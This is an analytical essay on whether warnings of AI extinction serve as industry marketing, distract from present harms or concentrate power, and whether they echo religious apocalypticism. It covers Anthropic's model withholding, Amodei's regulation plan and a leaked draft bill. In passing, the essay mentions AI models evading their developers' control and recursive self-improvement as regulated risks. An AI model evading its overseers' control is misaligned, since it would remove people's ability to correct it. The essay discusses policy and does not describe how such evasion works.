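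Critics of the industry can make their case without showing that warnings of extinction are a way of selling AI. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, an essay sympathetic to many of these critics, argues that talk of hype directs attention to the wrong place and confuses technical questions with political ones. Eight days before Seymour's article, Jacobin published Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026). Lovely accepts that AI poses existential risks and thinks that managing them will require taking on the companies.

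### Who gains from a warning

A warning of extinction may please investors and frighten customers, so whether it benefits the seller depends on who is listening.

Warnings of extinction most plausibly help AI companies with investors. Serazio argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, since nothing else would justify so much capital. His example is Anthropic. In the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026), the company published a 19,000-word essay on the dangers of AI, weakened its own safety pledge, withheld its most powerful model, called for an industry slowdown, released the model anyway and filed to sell shares to the public. In November it raised about $81 billion in the largest share offering on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO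 ever* (November 2026).

A year of warnings clearly didn't scare investors away, but it is much harder to show that the warnings attracted them, because they could also see what Claude could do. Investors have been just as keen on companies whose leaders dismiss the danger. Those leaders would have had a reason to warn of extinction too if such warnings reliably raised share prices. Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release, and during that time its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a reporter that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". In 2018 Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped, and in 2016 Zuckerberg called such fears "more hysterical" than valid.

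They also needed it less, because Amazon and Meta already had profitable businesses and Nvidia sold chips to everybody. A young company with no product has to persuade investors and researchers that its work will matter enormously. OpenAI was in that position in 2015, when its founders warned that AI might do great damage.

When companies advertise AI to ordinary customers, they choose every word, and they promise convenience without mentioning extinction. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials and found themes of efficiency and "entrepreneurial empowerment". Companies have advertised AI as a way to organise a book club or write a child's fan letter.

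Americans have become more worried about AI while using it more. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that 49 per cent used chatbots, up from 33 per cent in 2024, although the question's wording had changed. Yet 40 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and only 16 per cent expected a positive one. About 63 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 2 per cent too slowly. In another Pew survey that June, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021.

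These figures don't show whether warnings help sales. Use may have grown because of the warnings, in spite of them, or because the chatbots got better. Fear doesn't seem to stop people from using AI. Adults under 30 are the most likely to expect it to harm society, and adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT. But only 6 per cent of adults in the survey used Claude, which is made by Anthropic, the company with the gloomiest reputation, compared with 44 per cent for ChatGPT. The comparison is rough because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses.

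Warnings can also lose a company goodwill. The title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* is a natural reply to Anthropic, and a marketing department would not want it. Axios reported in September 2026 that the laboratories were already in "full panic" about public dislike of AI before Coxon's warning. Members of Congress responded to him by demanding new rules. A company might welcome some of those rules, but it could hardly have chosen them in advance.

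### "Too dangerous to release"

A company can also give a more specific warning, that a model it has already built is too dangerous to release. The best-known early case is GPT-2, a program by OpenAI that could continue a piece of text. In February 2019 the company published only a much smaller version, saying that people might misuse the full one to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Newspapers reported that the program was too dangerous to release. Some researchers complained that they couldn't check the company's claims.

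OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full program that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics often call the episode a stunt. The announcement brought GPT-2 far more attention than a research paper normally gets, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July, though it had many other reasons to do so. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, so OpenAI seems to have overestimated its danger. But the company had warned about spam and fake news, not extinction, and it seems to have been roughly right about where such programs were heading, since later ones put large amounts of machine-written text on the internet.

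Anthropic withheld a far more capable model in 2026. Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, reports chief executive Dario Amodei's October account of the decision. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, it gave access only to a few partners, who used the models to defend computer systems. Amodei wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

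He was answering a critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, and had good reason to make the sacrifice sound large. Nobody can check what Anthropic would have earned by releasing the models in February. Limiting a product to a few chosen partners is also an old way to make others want it. Still, four months is a long time in a field where rivals catch up quickly. In October Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software weaknesses. Amodei also said that rivals sometimes cite Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a reason not to buy from it, which suggests that at least some customers see caution as a defect.

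Anthropic's reputation for dangerous models then began to hurt its business. In June 2026 the American government imposed export controls on two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. DiMolfetta reports in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (2026) that the government cited national security and that Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers. The order was meant to keep foreign nationals from using them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Officials might have acted on the models' abilities alone, even if Anthropic had never warned anybody. But a company that has spent months describing its product as a danger to civilisation is in a weak position to object when the government agrees. The shutdown didn't ruin Anthropic, which completed its record share offering five months later.

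### Evidence from surveys and experiments

Researchers do not seem to have published any experiment on whether warnings of extinction make people think AI is more capable, or more willing to buy it or invest in it. This gap is surprising because much of the argument about criti-hype depends on the answer. Researchers could show several groups of business customers the same description of an AI product, adding a warning of extinction for one group and a warning about ordinary errors for another, and then ask everyone how capable they think the product is and what they would pay for it. They could repeat the test with investors, who may react differently.

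The closest studies do not measure whether warnings of extinction help sell AI. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and matched 89 people's answers from before and after. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it, while 20 per cent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The median estimate after the event was 70 per cent.

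This is some evidence that a warning can persuade newcomers that AI is dangerous, but the audience was small and had chosen to attend, and one of the two researchers had written the book. Nobody asked the audience whether they now wanted to subscribe to a chatbot. The speaker wanted governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, so listeners who agreed with him might well have become less willing to subscribe.

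An earlier survey suggests that people don't associate uncontrollable AI with a useful product. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 1,100 people rated statements about what AI might do within ten years, on scales where a negative number means a low rating. The statement that humans can no longer control AI scored 57 per cent for risk and minus 24 per cent for benefit. This counts somewhat against the theory that people take danger as a sign of quality. But the respondents were judging a future rather than a product on offer, and investors could find a frightening machine attractive for other reasons.

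### Do the companies warn in order to sell?

Warnings about AI are older than the companies that build it. I. J. Good wrote about the possible extermination of the human race in 1959, and Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* the year before OpenAI's founders announced the company. But a company can use an old warning to sell its product, and Seymour points out that fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI. The founders seem to have believed the warning before they built a company around it. It also helped them recruit and raise money, so their belief and their interests supported each other from the beginning.

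Many of the people who give the warning have no AI to sell. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban, which would end much of the leading companies' business. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers, and in September 2026 he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". Such people may gain readers, donations or fame from their warnings, but wanting those things is different from wanting to sell AI. A critic could reply that they still help the companies by making AI sound powerful, but that would be a claim about who gains from the warnings rather than why people give them.

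Some employees have also acted against their own financial interests. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". He accused the company of gambling with people's lives shortly before it sold shares, and someone who wanted to raise its value would have had easier ways to do it.

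Another reply is that industries with dangerous products usually deny the danger, which suggests that warnings don't help sales. In 1954 American cigarette companies took out advertisements in hundreds of newspapers saying there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer. Thirty years earlier, the engineer Thomas Midgley had washed his hands in a leaded petrol additive in front of reporters to show that it was safe.

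The comparison with tobacco companies isn't as strong as it looks, because causing cancer doesn't make a cigarette more useful, while an AI's danger and usefulness can come from the same ability. A program that can find the weak points in a bank's computers could help a thief rob the bank or help the bank repair them, so a warning about the program also describes what it can do for a customer. Weapons makers are a closer comparison. They do boast about destruction, but they promise that the buyer will control it, and they don't advertise a missile by saying that it might choose its own target and kill the buyer.

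Sam Altman's statements are the hardest to explain simply. In February 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023, when OpenAI had a very popular product, he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." If warnings were mainly a way of selling AI, he might have been expected to warn more as his need for money grew. He may instead have used fear when OpenAI needed recruits and reassurance when it needed customers. Or he may have changed his mind after seeing that ChatGPT mostly did what people asked. His support for Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026 doesn't fit neatly with any of these explanations.

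A speaker can also be neither sincere nor lying. Tech Policy Press' *Expanding Hype Literacy to Protect Democracy* argues that people who produce hype often don't care whether their claims are true. It says investors encourage founders to paint the most ambitious picture possible, and mentions Y Combinator, the start-up programme that Altman once ran. In such a culture, a founder may repeat a story because it works, without asking whether he believes it. That could explain vague promises of a transformed world, but it is less convincing for Hubinger, who gave a number and works on the problem every day.

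Companies and their employees can have different motives, too. Seymour asks why a senior employee would make such a statement with his company's approval. Hubinger may believe what he says, while the company may allow it because the statement doesn't harm its reputation as the responsible developer, or because its safety researchers would leave if it silenced them. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without seeing the company's internal discussions, and nobody has published any that show executives planning to use warnings of extinction as a sales pitch.

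### How much an interested warning is worth

Even if readers can't tell why someone is warning of extinction, they can ask how much the warning should change their minds. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. He also quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed" in news coverage, where reporters tend to assume that the people who make AI know best.

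Suppose the reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain danger is real. An AI firm would warn about it with probability 0.8 if it were real. Because warnings help the firm to raise money, it would also warn with probability 0.4 if it were not. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that the danger is real once the firm has warned:

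(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.08 / 0.44 ≈ 0.18

Her estimate should rise from 10 to about 18 per cent. The firm's interest makes its warning weak evidence, but it is still evidence, because the firm is twice as likely to warn when the danger is real. If a scientist with nothing to sell would give the same warning with probability 0.8 when the danger was real and 0.08 when it was not, that scientist's warning would raise her estimate from 10 to about 53 per cent.

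The warning would not be evidence either way only if the firm were equally likely to give it whether or not the danger was real. A critic who treats the warning as evidence against the danger has to argue that the firm would warn more readily about an imaginary danger than a real one. That could be true, since the cigarette companies hid a real danger. If the firm would warn with probability 0.2 when the danger was real and 0.4 when it was not, the estimate would fall to about 5 per cent. But the history of tobacco can support either side, because it suggests both that companies which admit a danger are unusual and perhaps sincere, and that a company with a deadly product would keep quiet. Anthropic published its own break-ins, which is some evidence that it doesn't hide every real danger, although the owners of the computers might have noticed anyway.

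Several warnings from people at the same company are weaker evidence than they seem. With the original numbers, a second, fully independent warning would raise the estimate from 18 to about 31 per cent. But Coxon and Hubinger had worked at the same company and probably read many of the same arguments. People who already fear AI are also more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, so it has many worried employees partly because of who applies. Outside testers who could examine the unreleased models, and whose pay didn't depend on the result, would give the reader a better reason to change her estimate than another worried employee would.

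## Do these predictions divert attention from present harms and concentrate power?

A warning of extinction can have some value as evidence and still do harm. Critics say such warnings draw attention away from the damage AI is already doing and give control of AI to the people who issue them. Either criticism could be true without the other. A government might neglect the victims of biased software without giving AI companies new power, or protect those victims while granting a few companies a monopoly.

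### The distraction argument

In June 2023, a month after the statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial quoted by *Big bang, low bar*. Britain's House of Lords later said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. That article argues that the usual list of immediate harms also fits the global South poorly. It cites Kenya, where misinformation was doing damage before the large language models behind today's chatbots existed.

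Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuild the argument from articles and interviews in the press. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, so the group isn't entirely neutral. Slightly simplified, their version has two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
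   - hype and investment in AI increase;
   - technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while calling for self-regulation;
   - AI companies steer the discussion towards future risks;
   - politicians focus their proposals on AI that may exist later.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with the harm AI does today.

The conclusion, that talk of existential risk does distract people, follows if both premises are true. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both.

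Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, reaching $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that warnings caused this, and think it more likely that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. That is a good explanation for 2023, although OpenAI's founders had used a warning to attract support years earlier. Swoboda and colleagues rightly add that the new money could also pay for work on present harms, but they don't show that it did.

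They also accept that executives are prominent in policy debates, but attribute this to wealth and existing power, noting that tobacco and energy executives were prominent too, though they usually played dangers down. Later events give the critics some support. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the leading laboratories signed a voluntary agreement to "self-police" at the White House on 29 September 2026, about two weeks after several executives had called for a slowdown. But two months later, some of the same executives were asking for binding limits.

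Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies steer the discussion towards the future. They point out that Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" in 2024 and took the feature offline, but one response to a scandal is weak evidence of how companies frame the wider debate. Their stronger example is that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks, which a company would be unlikely to do if it wanted regulators to be afraid.

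Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. In 2025 he signed a law on catastrophic risk, SB 53, and another on companion chatbots. The British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 fits the critics' account better, because three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally deal with global dangers, much as climate summits give less time to local air pollution.

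They reject the second premise because attention isn't always zero-sum, and concern about one danger can make people look harder at other dangers. They concede some trade-offs. Someone worried about bias might pay to clean up the data used to train a model, while someone worried about extinction might consider that useless.

Calling extinction risk a distraction also assumes that it matters less than present harms. A doctor who leaves a sprained wrist to treat a heart attack isn't distracted. To prove the charge, a critic therefore has to show both that attention has moved and that extinction risk doesn't deserve it. Many critics do think the risk is negligible, but they have to support that view with evidence about AI rather than about newspapers.

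### Headlines, grants and committee hearings

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge on ordinary people. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 from Britain and the rest from the United States. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a catastrophic threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ only in subject. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

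The headlines about catastrophe worked as warnings, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the smaller rise could easily be chance. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, these ratings should have fallen.

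One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for their many comparisons. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which could also be due to chance. People in that experiment thought immediate harms were much more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

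This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people stop worrying about bias or deepfakes. But a participant can rate both dangers highly, whereas a parliamentary committee has limited time, and any hours it spends on superintelligence are unavailable for deepfakes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Reading five headlines in a survey is also far less exposure than years of news coverage.

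Grant money is more like a limited budget than attention is, but the main funders of work on present harms did not cut their funding when the warnings spread in 2023. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 for five years in 2021 and $1.33 million for three years in August 2023. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for efforts focused on present harms.

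Google searches for most of the best-known critics, and for the organisations that study present harms, also held steady or rose. Some of the growth must have come from general excitement about AI. In a simple statistical model that allows for this, interest in existential risk had little clear effect on most of the searches. The main exception was copyright, where interest was about 0.3 standard deviations lower when interest in existential risk was one standard deviation higher. Swoboda and colleagues rely on figures of this kind to argue that the worry is overstated. But the figures end in 2023, and nobody knows how much attention the campaigners would have received if the public had never heard of superintelligence.

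Grants and searches don't measure legislators' time. A direct test would count the hearings and staff hours that legislatures gave to each subject before and after the spring of 2023, and compare them with the same counts for subjects unrelated to AI. Laws and policies are weaker evidence because they don't show what governments neglected.

Oldenburg and Papyshev looked for the competing visions of AI in national AI policies. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a threshold for regulation at 10²⁶ computing operations. They argue that this treats computing power itself as the danger and pushes labour and economic harms aside. However, the order also dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. Britain's AI Security Institute studies catastrophic risks as well as misuse and bias. In Brazil, Russia and China, they found policies built mostly around economic development and national independence.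 They admit that they can't explain how policymakers come to adopt ideas about AI, so their findings show that the policies resemble the visions but don't prove that the visions influenced them.

President Trump's revocation of Biden's order in January 2025 counts against the distraction argument. He revoked the provisions on bias along with the rest, and issued a new order about American leadership in AI. People who wanted protection from present harms lost it because Trump wanted the United States to lead in AI, not because he feared extinction.

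### Doubt and danger

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, thinks AI executives protect themselves by talking about enormous future dangers, which makes present harms look small and lets the executives argue that only the makers of AI can control it. Kayser-Bril considers this the opposite of the tobacco industry's approach. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence against smoking, and they decided to ask for more research instead of disputing the findings directly. Many other industries later copied them.

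Kayser-Bril's main evidence is the timing. In early 2023 the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. The letter asking for a pause and the statement on extinction came next. None of the executives who signed the letter complied with it. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's words and moments later praised the "voluntary rules" that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril writes that she pushed to weaken much of the Act a few months later.

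The sequence doesn't show that fear of extinction weakened the law, though it is suggestive. In late 2023 the strongest resistance to rules for the most general models came from France, Germany and Italy, whose governments talked about competitiveness and wanted to protect European companies such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The final Act also kept its rules on discrimination and added duties for the companies that make the most powerful models.

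Kayser-Bril thinks executives probably noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it; he doesn't claim to have found a conspiracy. He also mentions a lawsuit in which Meta and YouTube, accused of designing addictive products, argued that the evidence against them was too weak. Technology companies can evidently dispute the evidence of present harms, as the tobacco industry did, while other companies, or even the same ones, warn about the future.

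Predictions of danger can also be used to argue for keeping AI in a few hands. If a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, its developer has to be able to refuse dangerous requests and cut off users who make them. The developer can do this while the model runs only on the developer's computers. Once people can download the model, they can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models for this reason. The reasoning is sound for models that really are that dangerous, but it also supports the business model of companies that sell access to closed models.

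It also leaves open who should hold the closed models. Oldenburg and Papyshev observe that even MIRI's proposed ban concentrates power, because it favours experts and central coordination over ordinary democratic debate.

### What Amodei's plan would require

Dario Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that how dangerous AI is depends on who builds it and how. He rejects the idea that building it is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He founded Anthropic partly to start what he calls a Race to the Top, in which careful companies attract the best staff and rivals have to copy their precautions. He says this works better for a company in the lead, and admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. His theory therefore gives Anthropic a safety reason to seek the lead, which it would also want for commercial reasons.

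The essay, published at the end of November, outlines a law with five elements:

- companies would have to assess the risks of their models;
- outsiders would test and audit them;
- evaluators would work inside the laboratories with access like an employee's;
- speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of building better AI;
- a further set of rules would pace the most advanced development.

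VandeHei and Allen report that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might overtake democratic ones and because AI could do so much good.

The plan would bind Anthropic. The company has already begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei said it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, nevertheless called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that its requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

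Fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If a hypothetical audit cost $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it on the audit, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half. Lowe Doescher (2026) makes a related argument about motive in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, saying that Anthropic can't afford to lose the industry's "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps growing extremely fast.

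The reach of Sacks's objection depends on which companies the law would cover. Amodei is proposing rules for frontier AI, the most advanced models, and Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly said regulation should spare smaller companies not working on them. A program that books dentist appointments would then need no embedded evaluator. But Anthropic presumably worries most about competitors that are about to reach the frontier, and they would have to start paying the costs of regulation just as they became a threat.

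Sacks had also asked in September why laboratories need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). They don't need it, as Anthropic's six-week delay shows. But a company that stops alone may be overtaken by one that doesn't, and Amodei answers that only a law can make everybody comply.

Critics on the left worry about capture too, but want more regulation. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for thinking no rules are needed, and warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. He points out that Amodei's company is winning that competition, and concludes that people should take Amodei seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power. This conclusion is fair,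 because if AI is as dangerous as Amodei says, voters have a strong reason to want someone other than its makers in charge.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

In October, before Amodei published his plan, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Laboratories could pay their own evaluators if the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws.

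This was hard to reconcile with Anthropic's public statements. In June it had written in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that overriding state law should be "surgical". Its framework allowed this only if the federal rules were at least as strict, according to The Decoder, and included a system for assigning evaluators so that companies couldn't pick the most lenient one.

The draft infuriated safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and thought it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft put the June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz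 (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that people who circulate a bill are normally understood to be asking for what is in it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic promised to revise the draft. Amodei later said that he hadn't read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

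The draft is better evidence of capture than the November essay, because it shows what the company asked for when it didn't expect the public to read it. But it supports Hashim's fear that the rules will hardly restrain the largest companies, rather than Sacks's fear that only those companies will be able to afford to comply. A company could want both enough paperwork to discourage newcomers and a high bar for stopping a release. The November plan was stronger, since it would let the government block training, but Amodei published it only after the backlash.

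### Do costly rules count against capture?

A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its rivals more. Suppose a rule costs the leading company $50 million a year but keeps out a competitor that would have taken $200 million a year of its profit. The leading company is $150 million a year better off with the rule. Defenders of Amodei can still argue that a company trying to capture its regulator wouldn't ask for rules that hurt it. That argument has some merit, because most industries lobby against being audited, delayed or shut down, but it doesn't rule out a case like this one.

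The waiting period is harder to explain this way than the audits, because it burdens a company more the further ahead it is. The laboratory with the strongest model would be unable to use it for research for two or three months. If weaker models didn't trigger the wait, rivals could use those months to catch up. But if every leading laboratory had to wait equally long, their ranking would stay the same and the leader could keep its place with less effort. The effect on competition would depend on how a law set these terms.

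A company also risks little by proposing a rule that would burden it if the rule is unlikely to pass. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) had described the September warnings running into "political intransigence", and no new law had passed by the start of December. Anthropic's voluntary steps are therefore more informative than its proposals, because the company has already made the sacrifice they required, although six weeks is a small one.

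The warnings also haven't made the executives popular with the politicians who would write the rules. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that politicians were losing patience with AI leaders and had come to see them as a liability. If the warnings were a bid for power, it was going badly by the autumn of 2026, though that doesn't show that nobody was making one.

### The missing quadrant

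Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the quarrel between extremes leaves out a more useful position. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they never meant that AI was unimportant. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) chart how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects, such as regulation and the slowness of organisations.

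Many AI executives take only AI's power seriously, and so do some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slowing AI down as the main way to stay safe. Other people take only the obstacles it faces seriously and try to protect existing professions and institutions from change. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously. In their example from medicine, enthusiasts expect superintelligence to cure nearly every disease quickly, and sceptics answer, correctly, that clinical trials take years. The argument usually stops there, before anyone asks how to make trials faster without making them dangerous.

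This position also weakens the case for relying on a few trusted companies. Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become more resilient to misuse rather than depend on restricting access to models. Better protection for hospitals' computers, for example, would help whether the attacker used a closed model, a downloaded one or none.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is no more probable for being moderate, though its moderation can make it sound more believable than its rivals. It also isn't really a midpoint, since they agree with the enthusiasts about the technology and with the sceptics about the obstacles. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain why a middle ground between their view and the *AI 2027* scenario is hard to find.

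Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that AI can transform society and, independently, a 60 per cent chance that institutions will set the pace. The chance that both are true is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for a transformation that institutions can't slow. If the chance that institutions will set the pace is only 40 per cent, the two figures swap. The case for the missing quadrant, in which both are true, therefore depends on evidence about the institutional obstacles.

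Some of that evidence concerns AI research. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. If AI can't yet do such research alone, it is less likely to improve itself too fast for institutions to respond. The researchers plan to repeat the tests with better models, and if reviewers repeatedly accepted the papers, that would be a good reason to lower the 60 per cent.

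## Are these predictions religious stories in secular form?

Some critics think people expect AI to bring paradise or extinction mainly because of a much older religious story, rather than evidence about AI. The story appears in Jewish and Christian writings such as the Book of Revelation. In it, the present world is corrupt and will soon end violently. God will judge everyone, destroy the wicked and give the faithful a new and perfect world. Only a small group knows this is coming, because God has revealed it to them. Scholars call such writings apocalyptic, from the Greek word for an unveiling.

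### From monks to machines

The historian David Noble traced this influence in *The Religion of Technology* (1997), beginning in the ninth century, when some Christian thinkers started to treat the practical crafts as a way to recover the perfection that Adam lost in the Fall. Later believers connected inventions with Christ's thousand-year reign on earth, the millennium. Noble followed these hopes through Francis Bacon, who wanted science to restore human dominion over nature, to the space engineers, geneticists and AI researchers of his own time. He thought such hopes did harm, because people who expect technology to lift them out of the human condition tend to neglect what others need from technology.

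Noble's case is strongest where the engineers were believers, as many in the American space programme were. It is weaker for AI, where many of the leading researchers were atheists and he has to rely more on how closely their hopes resembled religious ones.

*Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2008) examines that similarity in popular science books, mainly those of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Geraci writes that early Jewish and Christian apocalypses expressed alienation from the world, longed for a heavenly one, and held that people would be given purified bodies so that they could live there. Moravec and Kurzweil were frustrated by slow brains and mortal bodies. They hoped that people would copy their minds into machines, think faster and live forever. Geraci and Robinson add that these writers divide the world into mind and body, and make matching divisions between machines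 and biology and between software and hardware.

This account fits hopes about AI much better than fears about it. Moravec expected people to join the machines, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect the machines to kill them. Geraci also admits in *Engineering Prophecies* that, although no apocalyptic vision has yet come true, Moravec and Kurzweil at least point to actual technical achievements, which he considers more promising than visionaries' reliance on something seen in the night.

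### Time, evil and authority

Stephen O'Leary, a scholar of communication, was more interested in why apocalyptic arguments persuade people. According to Reilly (2001), in *The Long View*, O'Leary's book *Arguing the Apocalypse* (1994) rejects the idea that a single cause, such as class conflict or social upheaval, produces all apocalyptic movements. The movements instead share a way of arguing about evil, time and authority. The speaker explains why the world contains so much suffering, announces that the end is near, and gives listeners a reason to trust him.

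William Miller, a farmer in New York State, persuaded thousands of Americans that Christ would return in about 1843. His authority came from having calculated the date from numbers in the Bible, and he and his colleagues answered their critics in print. Many of his followers had campaigned against slavery or alcohol. Berger's *Ends and Means* reports O'Leary's finding that they turned to Miller as they came to believe that such evils were too deeply rooted for reform to end.

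O'Leary calls this a move from a comic to a tragic view of history. In a comedy, people can learn from their mistakes in time, while a tragedy ends in catastrophe whatever anyone does. Yudkowsky made a partly similar move. He first wanted to speed up superintelligence, then spent two decades trying to make it safe, and now despairs of even the best-intentioned safety work. But he still thinks governments could prevent the catastrophe, and losing faith in a method after twenty years can be a reasonable response to its results.

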